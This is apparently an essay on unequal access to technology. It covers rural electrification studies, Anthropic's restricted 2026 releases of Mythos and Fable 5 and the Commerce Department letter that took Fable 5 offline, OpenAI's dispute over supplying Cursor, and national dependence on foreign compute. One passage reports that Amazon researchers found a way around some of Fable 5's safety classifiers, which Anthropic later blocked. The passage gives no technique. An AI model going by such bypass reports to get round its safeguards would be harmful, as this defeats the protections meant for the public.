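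They calculated from the rise in land values that the average farm household would have given up 24% of its annual income to have electricity. That was enough to justify building a line even where there were fewer than four farms per mile. About 60% of the benefit came from better homes, with light, running water and washing machines, and the rest came from more productive farming. A company could have collected only part of this benefit through its bills, which may help explain why lines that were worth building had looked like a bad investment.

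Some counties gained most of their access to electricity in the 1930s, while similar ones had to wait until the 1940s or 1950s. By 2000, four decades after the late group had caught up, the early group had 15% more people and 18% more jobs. Some of those people and jobs would otherwise have gone to other counties, so the figures do not measure a national gain. They do suggest that unequal access to a technology can leave lasting differences between places, even after everyone has it.

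### A connection without appliances

A randomised experiment in western Kenya found much less benefit. Lee, Miguel and Wolfram (2019), in *Experimental Evidence on the Economics of Rural Electrification*, studied 2,289 households near the grid but not connected to it. They offered households in randomly chosen communities a connection free, for $171 or for $284, instead of the usual $398. Nearly everyone accepted the free connection, but only 24% paid $171 and about 7% paid $284. Supplying a connection cost $1,226 on average, and would still have cost about $739 if everyone in a community had joined.

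About 16 and 32 months after getting electricity, the households were hardly better off. A combined index of economic outcomes rose by 0.02 standard deviations, well within the margin of error. Health and children's test scores did not measurably improve, although people reported being somewhat more satisfied with their lives. The households bought few new appliances and, in the second survey, used only about 11 kilowatt-hours of electricity a month.

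American farmers bought many more appliances. Within a year of one REA project's start, 84% of its members had bought irons and radios, 63% washing machines and 27% electric motors. Lewis and Severnini suggest that credit explains the difference, because federal programmes in the 1930s also lent money for wiring and appliances. Kenyan households were short of cash. 58% said they would buy a connection at a hypothetical price of $171, but only 27% said they would if they had to pay within six weeks. Yet few households outside the subsidised group bought home solar systems, which were typically available on credit, so a shortage of credit probably doesn't explain all of the difference.

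The American studies may also overstate the benefits, since neither assigned electricity at random, or the Kenyan study may have ended too early. A longer study gives little support to the second explanation. Masselus et al. (2024) followed 41 communities in rural Rwanda for up to ten years after the grid arrived. Almost half the households still had no connection, and electricity use had not grown.

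### Lending for wires and lending for AI

Public credit and user ownership brought electricity to American farms that the market had left unserved for decades. Electricity hardly changed in that time and is the same whichever plant generates it, so a line built in 1938 could still be useful when its loan ended in 1963. A lender could not safely give a cooperative 25 years to pay for an AI model that a better one may surpass within months. Data-centre buildings and their power supplies last much longer, so public computing power would be easier to finance this way than a model.

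Unlike a utility connecting a farm, an AI company can add a customer who already has an internet connection for almost nothing. But it pays for every answer, and the most capable models tend to cost the most to run. A subsidy for using the best models would therefore have to continue year after year, whereas a one-off loan can pay for a wire. The Kenyan results suggest that even free access may achieve little for people who lack the equipment, money or skills to use it, and AI users differ in all three.

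A cooperative that rented a closed AI model for its members would still depend on a wholesale supplier, as the farmers did. The REA could threaten to finance a diesel generator, but no group of ordinary customers could afford to train a frontier model. The cooperative's nearest equivalent to the generator would be an open-weight model on rented chips, which might be good enough to bargain with even if the members preferred the closed model.

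## Restricted and withdrawn access to Anthropic's strongest models in 2026

In April 2026 the AI developer Anthropic withheld a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, from nearly all its customers because it thought the model was too dangerous for general sale. In June it put Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with stronger safeguards, on general sale. Three days later, Anthropic switched Fable 5 off worldwide in response to a letter from the US Commerce Department. The model stayed off until 1 July.

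### Project Glasswing

Most large programs contain mistakes, some of which let an attacker crash a machine or take it over. Finding them used to take rare skill. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 7 April, reported that the company's Mythos Preview model had found thousands of serious flaws in a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in a line of the video software FFmpeg that automated tests had run five million times. The model found nearly all of the flaws without human guidance.

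Anthropic expected models this capable to spread before long, so it wanted the makers of important software to find and repair flaws in their own products before others could exploit them. Eleven organisations joined as launch partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 others got access to the model. Anthropic's only stated criterion for them was that they built or maintained critical software infrastructure, and it did not explain how it had chosen among the many organisations that do. Maintainers of open-source software could apply, but Anthropic described no application process for anyone else.

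Members shared up to $100m in free use, or almost $2m each if Anthropic divided it equally. After that they would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. At those rates, a hypothetical search of a large program that used 20m input tokens and 2m output tokens would cost $500 + $250 = $750. Many small companies could afford that, but they could not use the model without Anthropic's permission.

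When a developer warns that its own product is dangerous, it is also advertising the product. In *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), Woodward and Rogoyski of the University of Surrey count such warnings among the industry's promotional announcements. But the maintainers of OpenBSD, FFmpeg and the Linux kernel had fixed the flaws that Anthropic reported to them, so at least those flaws were real.

The security case for limited release is strong because the resulting fixes also protect people without access to Mythos. Once Linux's maintainers fix a flaw, a hospital becomes safer as soon as it installs the update. A few dozen software makers can therefore use the model to protect millions of people. But these fixes don't cover software the hospital wrote itself, and it may be slow to install updates. Woodward and Rogoyski suggest that the immediate problem may be that AI finds flaws faster than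 organisations can fix them. Security companies outside the project also had to compete with CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which had a tool their rivals could not buy.

Anthropic later invited about 150 more organisations, according to Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners*, which roughly quadrupled the membership.

### Applying to OpenAI

OpenAI was more willing to take applications. It had started its Trusted Access for Cyber programme in February, and a week after Anthropic's announcement it said it would open the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams. Applicants who proved more about themselves could reach higher tiers. The top tier included GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of OpenAI's model that refused fewer security requests. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) promised "clear, objective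 criteria" and argued that nobody should decide centrally who gets to defend themselves. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasted this with Anthropic's much shorter list.

OpenAI still decides who gets in. According to its guide to the programme, reviewers consider an applicant's identity, purpose and risk, and how much the applicant could strengthen the wider security community. An identity check can be the same for everyone, but judging an applicant's value to the community takes discretion and probably favours well-known firms. No contract or purchase guarantees access to GPT-5.5-Cyber, the later version of the specialised model. Approved customers are not allowed to pass their access on to clients, so a start-up could use the model to test its own software but could not build a testing service on it.

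OpenAI took a similar approach to biology with GPT-Rosalind, a model for drug discovery and other life sciences. At first only American companies could apply. The Decoder lists three requirements: legitimate research with a clear public benefit, proper controls against abuse, and use only by approved people in secure systems. On 5 June OpenAI opened applications to eligible organisations worldwide, as Tarre reported in *OpenAI updates GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026). American university laboratories can apply through a separate plan, described in OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*, but no one can get access through a subscription alone.

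### Three days on sale

On 2 June the White House issued an executive order that told federal agencies to set up a voluntary review system. Developers could show the government a new model up to 30 days before release and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" for early access, according to S&P Global (2026). The White House said at the time that it was not creating a mandatory licence, according to Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*.

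On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which are the same model with different safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of Glasswing partners, while Fable 5 went to the public. Smaller AI systems called classifiers checked what users asked Fable 5 and blocked anything that looked like a dangerous security task. Anthropic had set them to block many harmless requests too, to leave a margin for error. The US government and Britain's AI Security Institute helped test these safeguards before the launch.

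The letter from the Commerce Department reached Anthropic at 5:21pm on Friday 12 June. It required a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own employees, could use either model in the United States or abroad. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Requests from another company's software were even harder to sort, since they typically identify an account rather than an individual user. Within hours Anthropic had disabled both models for everyone, including Americans.

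### How one letter reached every user

Export controls require a government licence before certain goods or technologies go to foreign people or places. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs them, normally extends them by publishing a rule and inviting comments. It can also send a private "is-informed" letter, which informs one company that it now needs a licence and takes effect at once. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), by the law professor Alan Rozenshtein, explains that the bureau had used such letters before to stop sales of advanced chips to China. The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary licence applications, but the head of the bureau, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee in July that an is-informed letter does not need their formal approval.

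The letter covered foreign staff inside the United States through a doctrine called the "deemed export". If an American engineer shows controlled technology to a Canadian colleague in San Francisco, the law treats this as an export to Canada. The doctrine applies to people on temporary work visas but exempts permanent residents. Rozenshtein pointed out that such a control could shut out some of the researchers Anthropic needed to fix the problem.

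It is much less clear that a customer who sends a question to a model and gets an answer has received an export. The model's weights stay on the supplier's computers. The bureau had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under export control, which suggests that the law did not already cover it.

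Commerce could argue that access does give away part of the technology, because foreign developers can use a model's answers to train their own, a practice called distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* replies that engineers can also reconstruct source code, laboriously, from the version of a program that a computer runs, yet the deemed-export rule expressly excludes that version. Commerce could also argue that some of the model's outputs, such as instructions for a cyberattack, could themselves be controlled technology. But the letter named the two models and did not mention particular outputs.

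Commerce cited two legal grounds: a law that allows temporary controls on new technologies essential to national security, and a regulation against helping the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. The second ground fits poorly with a rule that also covered all Britons and Canadians. Rozenshtein thought the government's authority at least plausible, but he wrote on 15 June, a day before Bloomberg published the letter, and had to guess at the grounds. The two later analyses, which drew on the letter, were more sceptical. Mayer Brown called such a worldwide requirement on these grounds unprecedented.

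Legion LegalTech, a Fable 5 customer with employees in Canada, sued the government on 23 June and argued that Commerce had exceeded its powers. Commerce lifted the controls a week later. That removed the immediate harm to Legion but did not settle whether the government may impose such controls again.

### Two accounts of the danger

Researchers at Amazon had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards, and their report reached the government before the letter went out. Both sides accept this, but they disagree about how dangerous the discovery was and whether Anthropic had refused to deal with it.

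David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, defended the government, saying the method could help someone build a working cyber weapon. He said officials asked Anthropic to fix the fault or withdraw the model, and turned to export controls only when it refused. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* cites another official, quoted by Axios, who also said the administration had first tried to persuade Anthropic to pause. After The Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon's chief executive had complained to the White House, Kessler denied in July that the decision rested on a phone call. He said the government had assessed the risks itself, and pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department body that tests AI models.

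On the night of the shutdown, Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow fault. It later tested the report's findings on other models and published the results in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese developer Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, found the same software flaws. Every model Anthropic tried could reproduce the report's one demonstration of how to exploit a flaw. *Redeploying Fable 5* also says that the Commerce Department's testing centre found both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong.

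If Anthropic's tests are sound, the order kept very little from foreign attackers, who could have used a Chinese model instead. Anthropic had an obvious interest in the result, but it named the models it tested, so the government could easily check its findings. The government's best point is that Anthropic had already turned down a request to withdraw the model when the letter came, so it has less reason to complain about the lack of warning. Anthropic left that request out of its published timeline. Anthropic's customers got no warning either, though they had not refused any request.

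The government's motives are also in dispute. Earlier in the year, it had tried to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk", and the company was fighting the Pentagon's blacklisting in court. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the new order. Rozenshtein noted reports that the government had no plans to control other models with similar abilities. Amazon's motives are less clear. It is a large investor in Anthropic, supplies it with computing power and sells its models, so Amazon also lost business from the shutdown.

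### What customers lost and what they could do

Anthropic said that Fable 5 had reached hundreds of millions of people. They lost access to the company's newest public model, but the shutdown was only an inconvenience for most of them because every other Claude model stayed available, including Opus 4.8. In the earlier example, a firm loses $2.1m when its supplier cuts it off, mostly because it goes three months without a working model. If the firm could send the same requests to Opus 4.8 after two days, it would lose about $33,000 in earnings and spend little on moving.

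Hardly anyone had had time to build a product around abilities unique to Fable 5. A year later, the same letter would have done far more damage. Some customers were exposed without knowing it, because their software switched to the latest model automatically. Others could not switch models just by changing the name in their code. National Law Review advised businesses to check, before switching, whether their promises to clients, testing procedures or industry rules allowed it.

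Customers could get Fable 5 directly from Anthropic or through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, but all four routes closed together because the licence requirement applied to the model, whichever company's computers ran it. A second cloud provider protects a customer against a failure or dispute at the first, but not if the model's owner or the owner's government cuts off access.

According to Woodward and Rogoyski, business and government users in allied countries lost access to the models and had no contractual remedy. Anthropic apologised. After Fable 5 returned, subscribers on Anthropic's main paid plans could use it for up to half of their weekly allowance until 7 July, and after that they had to buy credits. Fable 5's users got no notice before they lost the service, whereas American railways after 1887 had to give ten days' notice of a price increase. The only party the users could plausibly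 sue was the government.

### Back in stages

Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first. On 26 June Lutnick exempted Anthropic's foreign staff, "certain trusted partners" and those partners' foreign employees from the model's licence requirement. Anthropic said the government had approved a set of American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Fable 5, which Anthropic had designed to be safe enough for the public, remained unavailable to everyone.

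| From | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | The public | A small number of Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 June | No customers | US organisations the government had approved |
| 1 July | The public, worldwide | Approved US organisations, with talks continuing about other partners |

Also on 26 June, another developer, which Mayer Brown's report does not name, announced that it would at first release its next models only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. The developer said it had told the government about the partners' participation, but did not say that officials had approved each one, as they did with customers for Mythos 5. For a few days in late June, an ordinary business could therefore get neither Anthropic's newest model nor this developer's, although Anthropic's older models were on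 sale.

Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June. The German broadcaster DW reported that Lutnick's letter, seen by Reuters, said Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and deal with them, among other conditions. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that it said blocked the reported method in over 99% of cases. The classifier also blocked more harmless requests during ordinary programming than before. Anthropic promised the government early access to future models that advance abilities relevant to national security, along with staff to work with its testers and computing power for the tests. Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own services on 1 July and to the cloud platforms soon afterwards.

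Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. The executive order had described a voluntary review, which would not require approval. When a member of Congress asked Kessler whether the government could make the next developer come forward, he answered that companies now knew the government had tools to limit a model's distribution if they did not follow the order's procedure.

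On 6 October Anthropic replaced the Glasswing arrangement with a larger Cyber Verification Program. Security professionals can now apply for access that Anthropic had offered mostly by invitation in April, although Anthropic still decides who qualifies. The program has three tiers, all of which include Mythos 5.1 and the company's other leading models, with fewer of the usual blocks on security work. Glasswing's members move into a tier called Specialized Access. These terms were still in place in mid-November.

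### Who should choose

Someone has to choose the customers in any limited release. Anthropic knew its model better than any official did and could act within days. But it was choosing among competing companies, and several of its launch partners were its own suppliers, investors or rivals. JPMorganChase was the only bank among the launch partners, and another bank with equally important software had no published test to pass and no way to appeal. Anthropic seems to have recognised this problem, since it suggested in April that an independent body might eventually run such projects.

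A government answers to more people than a company does, but in June Commerce acted through a private letter to one firm. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House committee, complained that major policies were increasingly made this way instead of through open rules that apply equally to everyone. CEPA, a Washington research institute, objected that the government had reviewed Fable 5 before its launch and then disabled it within a day of a corporate complaint. Anthropic did not dispute that the state should be able to block a dangerous model. The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for mandatory tests by qualified outsiders two days before the letter, as Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* recounts. He also wanted protection against favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

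Some critics thought the order made attacks more likely. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, quoted a security researcher who had reviewed the Amazon findings and found only questions that ordinary defenders would ask. By that reasoning, the shutdown took a repair tool away from far more defenders than attackers. *The Anthropic episode*, by the legal scholar Christakis, was more sympathetic to the government. He accepted that the government might have had a legitimate security concern and rejected the idea that it had aimed a "kill switch" at Europe.

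Christakis is probably right about the intention, since American customers lost Fable 5 along with everyone else and the government let it return worldwide in less than three weeks. But in Pettit's terms, a customer's exposure depends on whether officials are accountable for their decisions, whatever they intended. In June Commerce acted without a review by other departments, and Anthropic said the department's letter gave no specific details of the security concern. That would be a fair complaint even if the danger was as serious as Sacks said. The case for Glasswing is better because Anthropic withheld something its customers had never had, explained why in detail, and chose software makers that could pass much of the benefit on to everyone else.

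### Whether access will stay selective

Before the June letter, the policy writer Anton Leicht predicted that cheap and equal access to the best models was ending. In *Cut Off*, he gave three causes that he expected to reinforce one another.

The first reason for restricting access is security. Developers will hold back models that could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons until defenders have used them. They will also check customers more strictly to prevent distillation, because a developer cannot recover the cost of a model that a rival copies within six months.

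Leicht's second cause is a shortage of computing power. Every answer from a frontier model uses chips that could be serving somebody else. He thinks better engineering won't solve this, because it makes last year's abilities cheap while the newest ones keep getting more expensive. Developers short of chips will favour the customers who pay most, and the United States may want its own firms served first.

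Finally, Leicht expects that once US officials control access for security reasons, they will also use it as leverage in trade and other disputes. A new model would then go first to American security agencies, then to trusted defenders, and then to firms that pass strict checks. Most other people would get it months later, through a chatbot or a product that someone else designed.

Much of this happened within weeks. Anthropic gave Mythos to chosen defenders first, almost all of the launch partners were American companies, and in June the government decided who could have it. But the public's wait was shorter than Leicht feared. Fable 5 went on sale nine weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. When Fable 5 came back in July, it was available worldwide on Anthropic's developer platform, so a start-up in Nairobi could build on it as freely as one in New York.

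The computing shortage is less evident in these events. Anthropic did ration Fable 5 on its subscription plans, which fits the argument, but by usage and price rather than by country. How much the shortage matters also depends on how much a customer needs the best model. A law firm tidying up emails will be content with last year's model at a fraction of the price, but a bank whose attackers have this year's model needs it too, and has to apply for access.

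Nothing suggests that Washington asked any foreign government for a concession, and the conditions that Anthropic and the press described all concerned security. Washington also had a reason to end the ban quickly. Rozenshtein observed that a long ban could shake confidence in the whole American AI industry, and some foreign governments were already looking for alternatives. The risk of losing customers gives them some protection as a group, much as Amazon's need for rent protects its tenants as a group. It would do little for a single country or company that Washington had singled out.

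By the autumn Anthropic was selling its strongest abilities in two forms, one guarded and one that does unrestricted security work. A security team in Frankfurt could buy the guarded form as easily as one in Chicago. Both had to persuade Anthropic that they qualified for the unrestricted form, and the Frankfurt team could also lose access if the US Commerce Department sent another letter.

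## OpenAI's decision to stop supplying Cursor

Cursor is an editor in which programmers write software with the help of AI models, many of them from companies that sell competing tools. On 28 August 2026 one of those companies, OpenAI, announced that it would stop supplying Cursor because SpaceX, which Elon Musk runs, had bought Cursor. OpenAI acted on its own, under a clause in a contract, and gave 76 days' notice, whereas Anthropic's customers lost Fable 5 within hours of a government letter. OpenAI never stopped supplying Cursor, and the two companies made a new agreement in December.

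### What Cursor bought, and from whom

Cursor can finish a line of code as the programmer types, or take a request in plain English and change many files at once. Its maker, Anysphere, wrote the harness, the software that plans the work and navigates the customer's code. Users can choose which model does the reasoning, and the options include models from OpenAI and Anthropic as well as Cursor's own Composer models.

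Cursor's revenue grew very quickly. Sacra's *Why SpaceX bought Cursor* puts it at $65m in November 2024 and $200m the following April, and Tunguz put it at $2bn a year by April 2026. But Cursor paid for each request to an outside model, so its costs rose with its sales. OpenAI and Anthropic also sold their own coding tools, Codex and Claude Code. As the research firm IDC (2026) pointed out, two of Cursor's competitors therefore had influence over its costs and how fast the models in its product improved.

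OpenAI and Cursor disagree about how much Cursor needed OpenAI. Michael Truell, Cursor's chief executive, said OpenAI's models accounted for about 5% of its traffic. Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI replied that token counts are a poor guide to revenue or value, according to Simplify, a jobs site that summarises company news. Simplify also cites an anonymous claim that OpenAI had expected more than $1bn a year in revenue, based on the partnership's results in the spring. That much revenue is hard to reconcile with 5% of traffic, unless programmers were saving OpenAI's models for their hardest and most expensive work, or OpenAI's share had dropped since the spring. Cursor probably relied more on Anthropic, whose Claude models handled a large share of its use.

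### From purchase to new agreement

SpaceX absorbed Musk's AI company, xAI, and its Grok models in February 2026. In April it agreed to help Cursor train models. SiliconANGLE's *SpaceX partners with Cursor on AI training, floats potential $60B acquisition* (2026) reported that the agreement gave SpaceX the option to buy Cursor for $60bn by the end of the year or pay $10bn for the collaboration. SpaceX took up the option in June, days after its shares began trading, and paid in its own stock. Fortune (2026) reported that the market then valued SpaceX at $2.64tn, so the price was about 2.3% of SpaceX's value. The purchase closed on 14 August.

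OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* proposed to stop supplying Cursor on 12 November and said Cursor would get no new models before then. OpenAI's main reason was that it could not trust SpaceX to keep to its terms. It said that after Musk bought Twitter, the company broke its contract with OpenAI, and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had also violated OpenAI's terms. SpaceX now owned both businesses. OpenAI added that it had a greater duty to control how customers used its next model, Astra, which it was treating as a possible danger to computer security.

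OpenAI also had to decide quickly, because the contract let it cancel only within a limited time after Cursor changed hands. OpenAI did not say how long it had, but it said it had chosen the latest date it could, 12 November, which was exactly 90 days after the purchase closed.

Musk replied that he "couldn't care less". According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Ends Cursor Partnership Over SpaceX Buyout*, Truell said the companies were still talking and that he expected little effect on most users. Anthropic promised more computing power for Claude inside Cursor.

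After a cutoff, programmers could still have connected their own OpenAI accounts to Cursor and paid OpenAI directly. Some features would not have worked that way, including autocomplete and agents that run in the cloud, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November*. OpenAI also recommended its own Codex extension, which runs inside Cursor.

On 12 November OpenAI extended Cursor's access without setting a new end date. SpaceX renamed Cursor Grok Build at the end of the month, and on 2 December OpenAI announced the new agreement. Grok Build would keep OpenAI's models and gain the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build*). OpenAI said the agreement had stronger protections on how SpaceX could use its models and their outputs, but gave no details. Neither company disclosed the price.

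OpenAI has not explained why it changed its mind. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* repeats guesses from TechCrunch that OpenAI wanted more revenue before selling shares to the public, and that SpaceX hoped to rent data centres to OpenAI. Nobody has confirmed either guess.

### When refusing a rival pays

A company that supplies a competitor earns money from it and also strengthens it. Refusing supply means giving up those earnings in the hope of getting something better. Suppose 100,000 people use one supplier's model through somebody else's coding tool, and the supplier makes $100 a year on each of them after its computing costs. It makes $250 a year on each user of its own coding tool. (All of these figures are invented.)

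If the supplier refuses, it loses $10m a year. It gets some of this back from users who connect their own accounts, and more from users who move to its own tool. The remaining users stay where they are and pick another model. How many people move depends on whether they care more about the tool or the model:

| Effect on the supplier's yearly profit | Users prefer the tool | Users prefer the model |
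|---|---|---|
| Sales through the other company's tool | −$10m | −$10m |
| 20,000 users connect their own accounts | +$2m | +$2m |
| Users move to the supplier's own tool | 10,000 × $250 = +$2.5m | 50,000 × $250 = +$12.5m |
| Total | −$5.5m | +$4.5m |

In the first case, refusing makes sense only if weakening the rival is worth more than $5.5m a year to the supplier. It might be, because the rival could be learning from its users' work how to train its own model, or copying the supplier's model through distillation. In the second case, refusing is profitable even if the supplier gains nothing from the rival's troubles. A supplier therefore has the strongest reason to cut off a competitor when the competitor's users cannot do without the supplier's model, which is also when the cutoff does the most damage.

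Even in the second case, the two companies can usually do better by agreeing on a higher price. If the tool maker pays an extra $45 per user, the supplier makes $14.5m, as much as it would by refusing. The tool maker pays $4.5m more but keeps the 50,000 users it would have lost, so it gains if it was making more than $90 a year on each user. A credible threat to refuse can therefore be worth a lot to a supplier that intends to keep selling. An agreement is harder to reach when the supplier fears something that a higher price doesn't fix, such as distillation.

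Cursor looks more like the first case. Its users could choose Claude and several other models from the same menu, and Anthropic was eager to take OpenAI's place. IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) argued that leaving would strengthen Codex and that OpenAI had made access to its models a competitive weapon. This argument has some merit, since OpenAI was steering Cursor's users towards its own extension. But Codex and Cursor were competing before the purchase, and OpenAI kept selling to Cursor. The difference in August was that Cursor's owner had a rival family of models and a record of breaking OpenAI's terms.

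OpenAI's stated reason is therefore believable, but a commercial motive is still possible. OpenAI was willing to let its models' answers appear in SpaceX's software through users' own accounts, which is a little odd if it worried only about SpaceX collecting those answers. Perhaps it thought individual accounts would be easier to police. The December agreement doesn't settle the question, because OpenAI would have wanted tighter rules on outputs whether it feared distillation or wanted better terms.

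### Anthropic's refusals in 2025

Anthropic had cut off two competitors the year before. The first was Windsurf, a coding tool much like Cursor. OpenAI was reportedly about to buy Windsurf for around $3bn. In early June 2025 Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, said Anthropic had withdrawn nearly all the Claude capacity it supplied directly, with less than five days' notice. Windsurf looked for capacity from other companies that hosted Claude, and it let users connect their own Anthropic accounts. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, said it would be odd for Anthropic to be selling Claude to OpenAI. He also said the company was short of computing power and wanted to save what it had for long-term customers.

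OpenAI's purchase fell through. In July Google hired Mohan and some of his colleagues, and another start-up, Cognition, bought the rest of Windsurf. Windsurf's product had stayed much the same throughout. It had lost access to Claude because OpenAI was expected to buy it, and it regained access that month because Cognition bought it instead.

Wired reported on 1 August 2025 that Anthropic had revoked a second competitor's access to Claude, this time OpenAI's. Anthropic said OpenAI's engineers had been using Anthropic's coding tools before the launch of GPT-5, in breach of a term against using Claude to build competing products or train competing models. OpenAI replied that testing other companies' models was standard in the industry. Anthropic said it would still let OpenAI use Claude for benchmarks and safety tests.

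OpenAI could keep using its own models, so the refusal probably did it little harm. Windsurf had much more to lose and only days to prepare. Cursor had 76 days because its contract set a notice period.

### Competing products and retired models

OpenAI also forbids customers to use its models' outputs to develop competing models, and it says xAI has similar terms. Such rules are easy to defend as protection against distillation, but harder to apply to a customer like Cursor, which buys models and also trains some of its own. A term against competing products is broader, because each time an AI developer launches another product, such as an editor or a research assistant, more of its customers become its competitors without changing what they do.

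A customer that follows all of a developer's terms can still lose access to a model when the developer retires it. According to TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026), OpenAI gave six months' notice in June 2026 that GPT-5 and several other models would stop working on 11 December. GPT-5 was ten months old when OpenAI gave notice. Versions that customers had trained further would stop working on the same day.

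Google handles some retirements differently. From 1 December, it was due to redirect requests for two older Gemini models to newer ones automatically, according to TecAdmin's *AI Model Retirements 2026–2027* (2026). This keeps a customer's software running, but the answers and the bill may change without the customer choosing to switch.

Retiring a model can also raise prices. Suppose a firm uses GPT-5 mini to sort documents, sending it a billion input tokens a month and receiving 100 million output tokens. It pays $250 for input and $200 for output, or $450 in total. The replacement OpenAI recommends, GPT-6.1 Terra, would cost $1,500 ($1,000 for input and $500 for output). The smaller GPT-6 Luna would cost $150, and the firm has six months to test whether it is good enough. Retirement applies equally to all customers, so a supplier can't use it to single out a competitor.

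### How dependent Cursor was

Cursor's users kept the OpenAI models they already had, so the case doesn't show how many would have left without them, or how much worse the product would have become. But Cursor lost access to new models, and had to do without Astra until December, while programmers elsewhere could already get OpenAI's latest work.

Cursor had several alternatives to OpenAI's models. Anthropic was offering more access to Claude, SpaceX had Grok and was training another model jointly with Cursor, and Cursor had Composer. But Composer was less independent than it looked, because Cursor had built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot. Moonshot could not take back weights that Cursor had already downloaded, but American politicians could make them awkward to use. After two House committees investigated Chinese models, Cursor told them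 it would look into phasing such models out, according to UA.News' *Cursor considers phasing out Chinese AI models*.

Losing Claude would have hurt Cursor much more than losing OpenAI's models, but its new owner, SpaceX, gave it some protection against that. Anthropic had agreed in May to pay SpaceX $1.25bn a month for computing power until 2029, according to SpaceX's share prospectus (quoted in Willison, 2026). Either side could end the agreement with 90 days' notice. Anthropic could stop selling Claude to Cursor, but doing so would antagonise a company that rents it $15bn of computing power a year. In Emerson's terms, Cursor now belonged to a company on which its main supplier depended.

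Some of Cursor's other suppliers were worse off after the purchase. Cursor had rented computing power from several smaller companies, including Fireworks AI, Together AI and Baseten. ABI Research warned that SpaceX might move this work to its own data centres, a customer's decision on which these companies depended as Cursor had depended on OpenAI's.

Even a rich company can depend on someone else's AI. SpaceX was one of the five most valuable companies in America and had its own frontier models, but for three months OpenAI refused to sell it new ones for Cursor. A programmer working alone could get them with an ordinary OpenAI account. OpenAI refused SpaceX because it was a rival, and a poorer company that competed with nobody would have had less reason to fear such a refusal.

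SpaceX's wealth mattered more after OpenAI refused to keep supplying Cursor. SpaceX could offer Cursor's users other models while it negotiated with OpenAI, and it had a popular product that OpenAI wanted to sell through. A small start-up that loses its only supplier can also negotiate, but it may run out of money before reaching a deal.

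## Countries that rely on foreign chips, data centres and models

About 90% of the computing power for frontier AI is in the United States and China, according to *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index the Washington think tank CNAS published in April 2026 and updated in August. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) puts almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters in the United States alone. Both figures date from mid-2025. Together they imply a share of roughly 15% for China and about 10% for all other countries.

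Foreign companies run some of the data centres in that last tenth. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 775 data centres outside the United States and concluded that a country does not necessarily control a data centre built on its own territory if a foreign company operates it.

Other countries will find it hard to catch up by spending. Carnegie expects the biggest American technology companies to spend some $670bn on computing clusters in 2026, about 2% of US GDP. Abu Dhabi's new AI cloud for its government, a very large project by most countries' standards, has a budget of $3.54bn, about 0.5% of the American companies' expected spending.

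### Growth that depends on another economy

The Brazilian economist Theotonio Dos Santos described an older form of this problem in *The Structure of Dependence* (1970). He called a country dependent when its economy expands or shrinks largely in response to another economy that can grow on its own. In the Latin America of his day, new factories needed machines and patents that only foreign companies could supply, so a country could industrialise only as fast as its exports earned the foreign currency to pay for them.

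A country that wants AI data centres today must import the chips. This takes money and sometimes an American licence, and the country will need both again when the chips become outdated. But this kind of dependence need not last. South Korea and Taiwan grew rich while relying on foreign technology and customers, and Taiwan now manufactures the chips that American companies design.

Dos Santos was interested in how countries develop over decades, while the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman asked what a powerful state can do to a weaker one immediately. They studied networks in which most traffic passes through a few hubs, such as the messaging system that banks use for international payments. As Woodward and Rogoyski explain, a state with authority over a hub can cut an opponent off, which Farrell and Newman call the chokepoint effect. It can also watch the traffic, which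 they call the panopticon effect. In AI, the hubs are a handful of models and the clouds that serve them, and the order that took Fable 5 offline in June 2026 was an example of the chokepoint effect.

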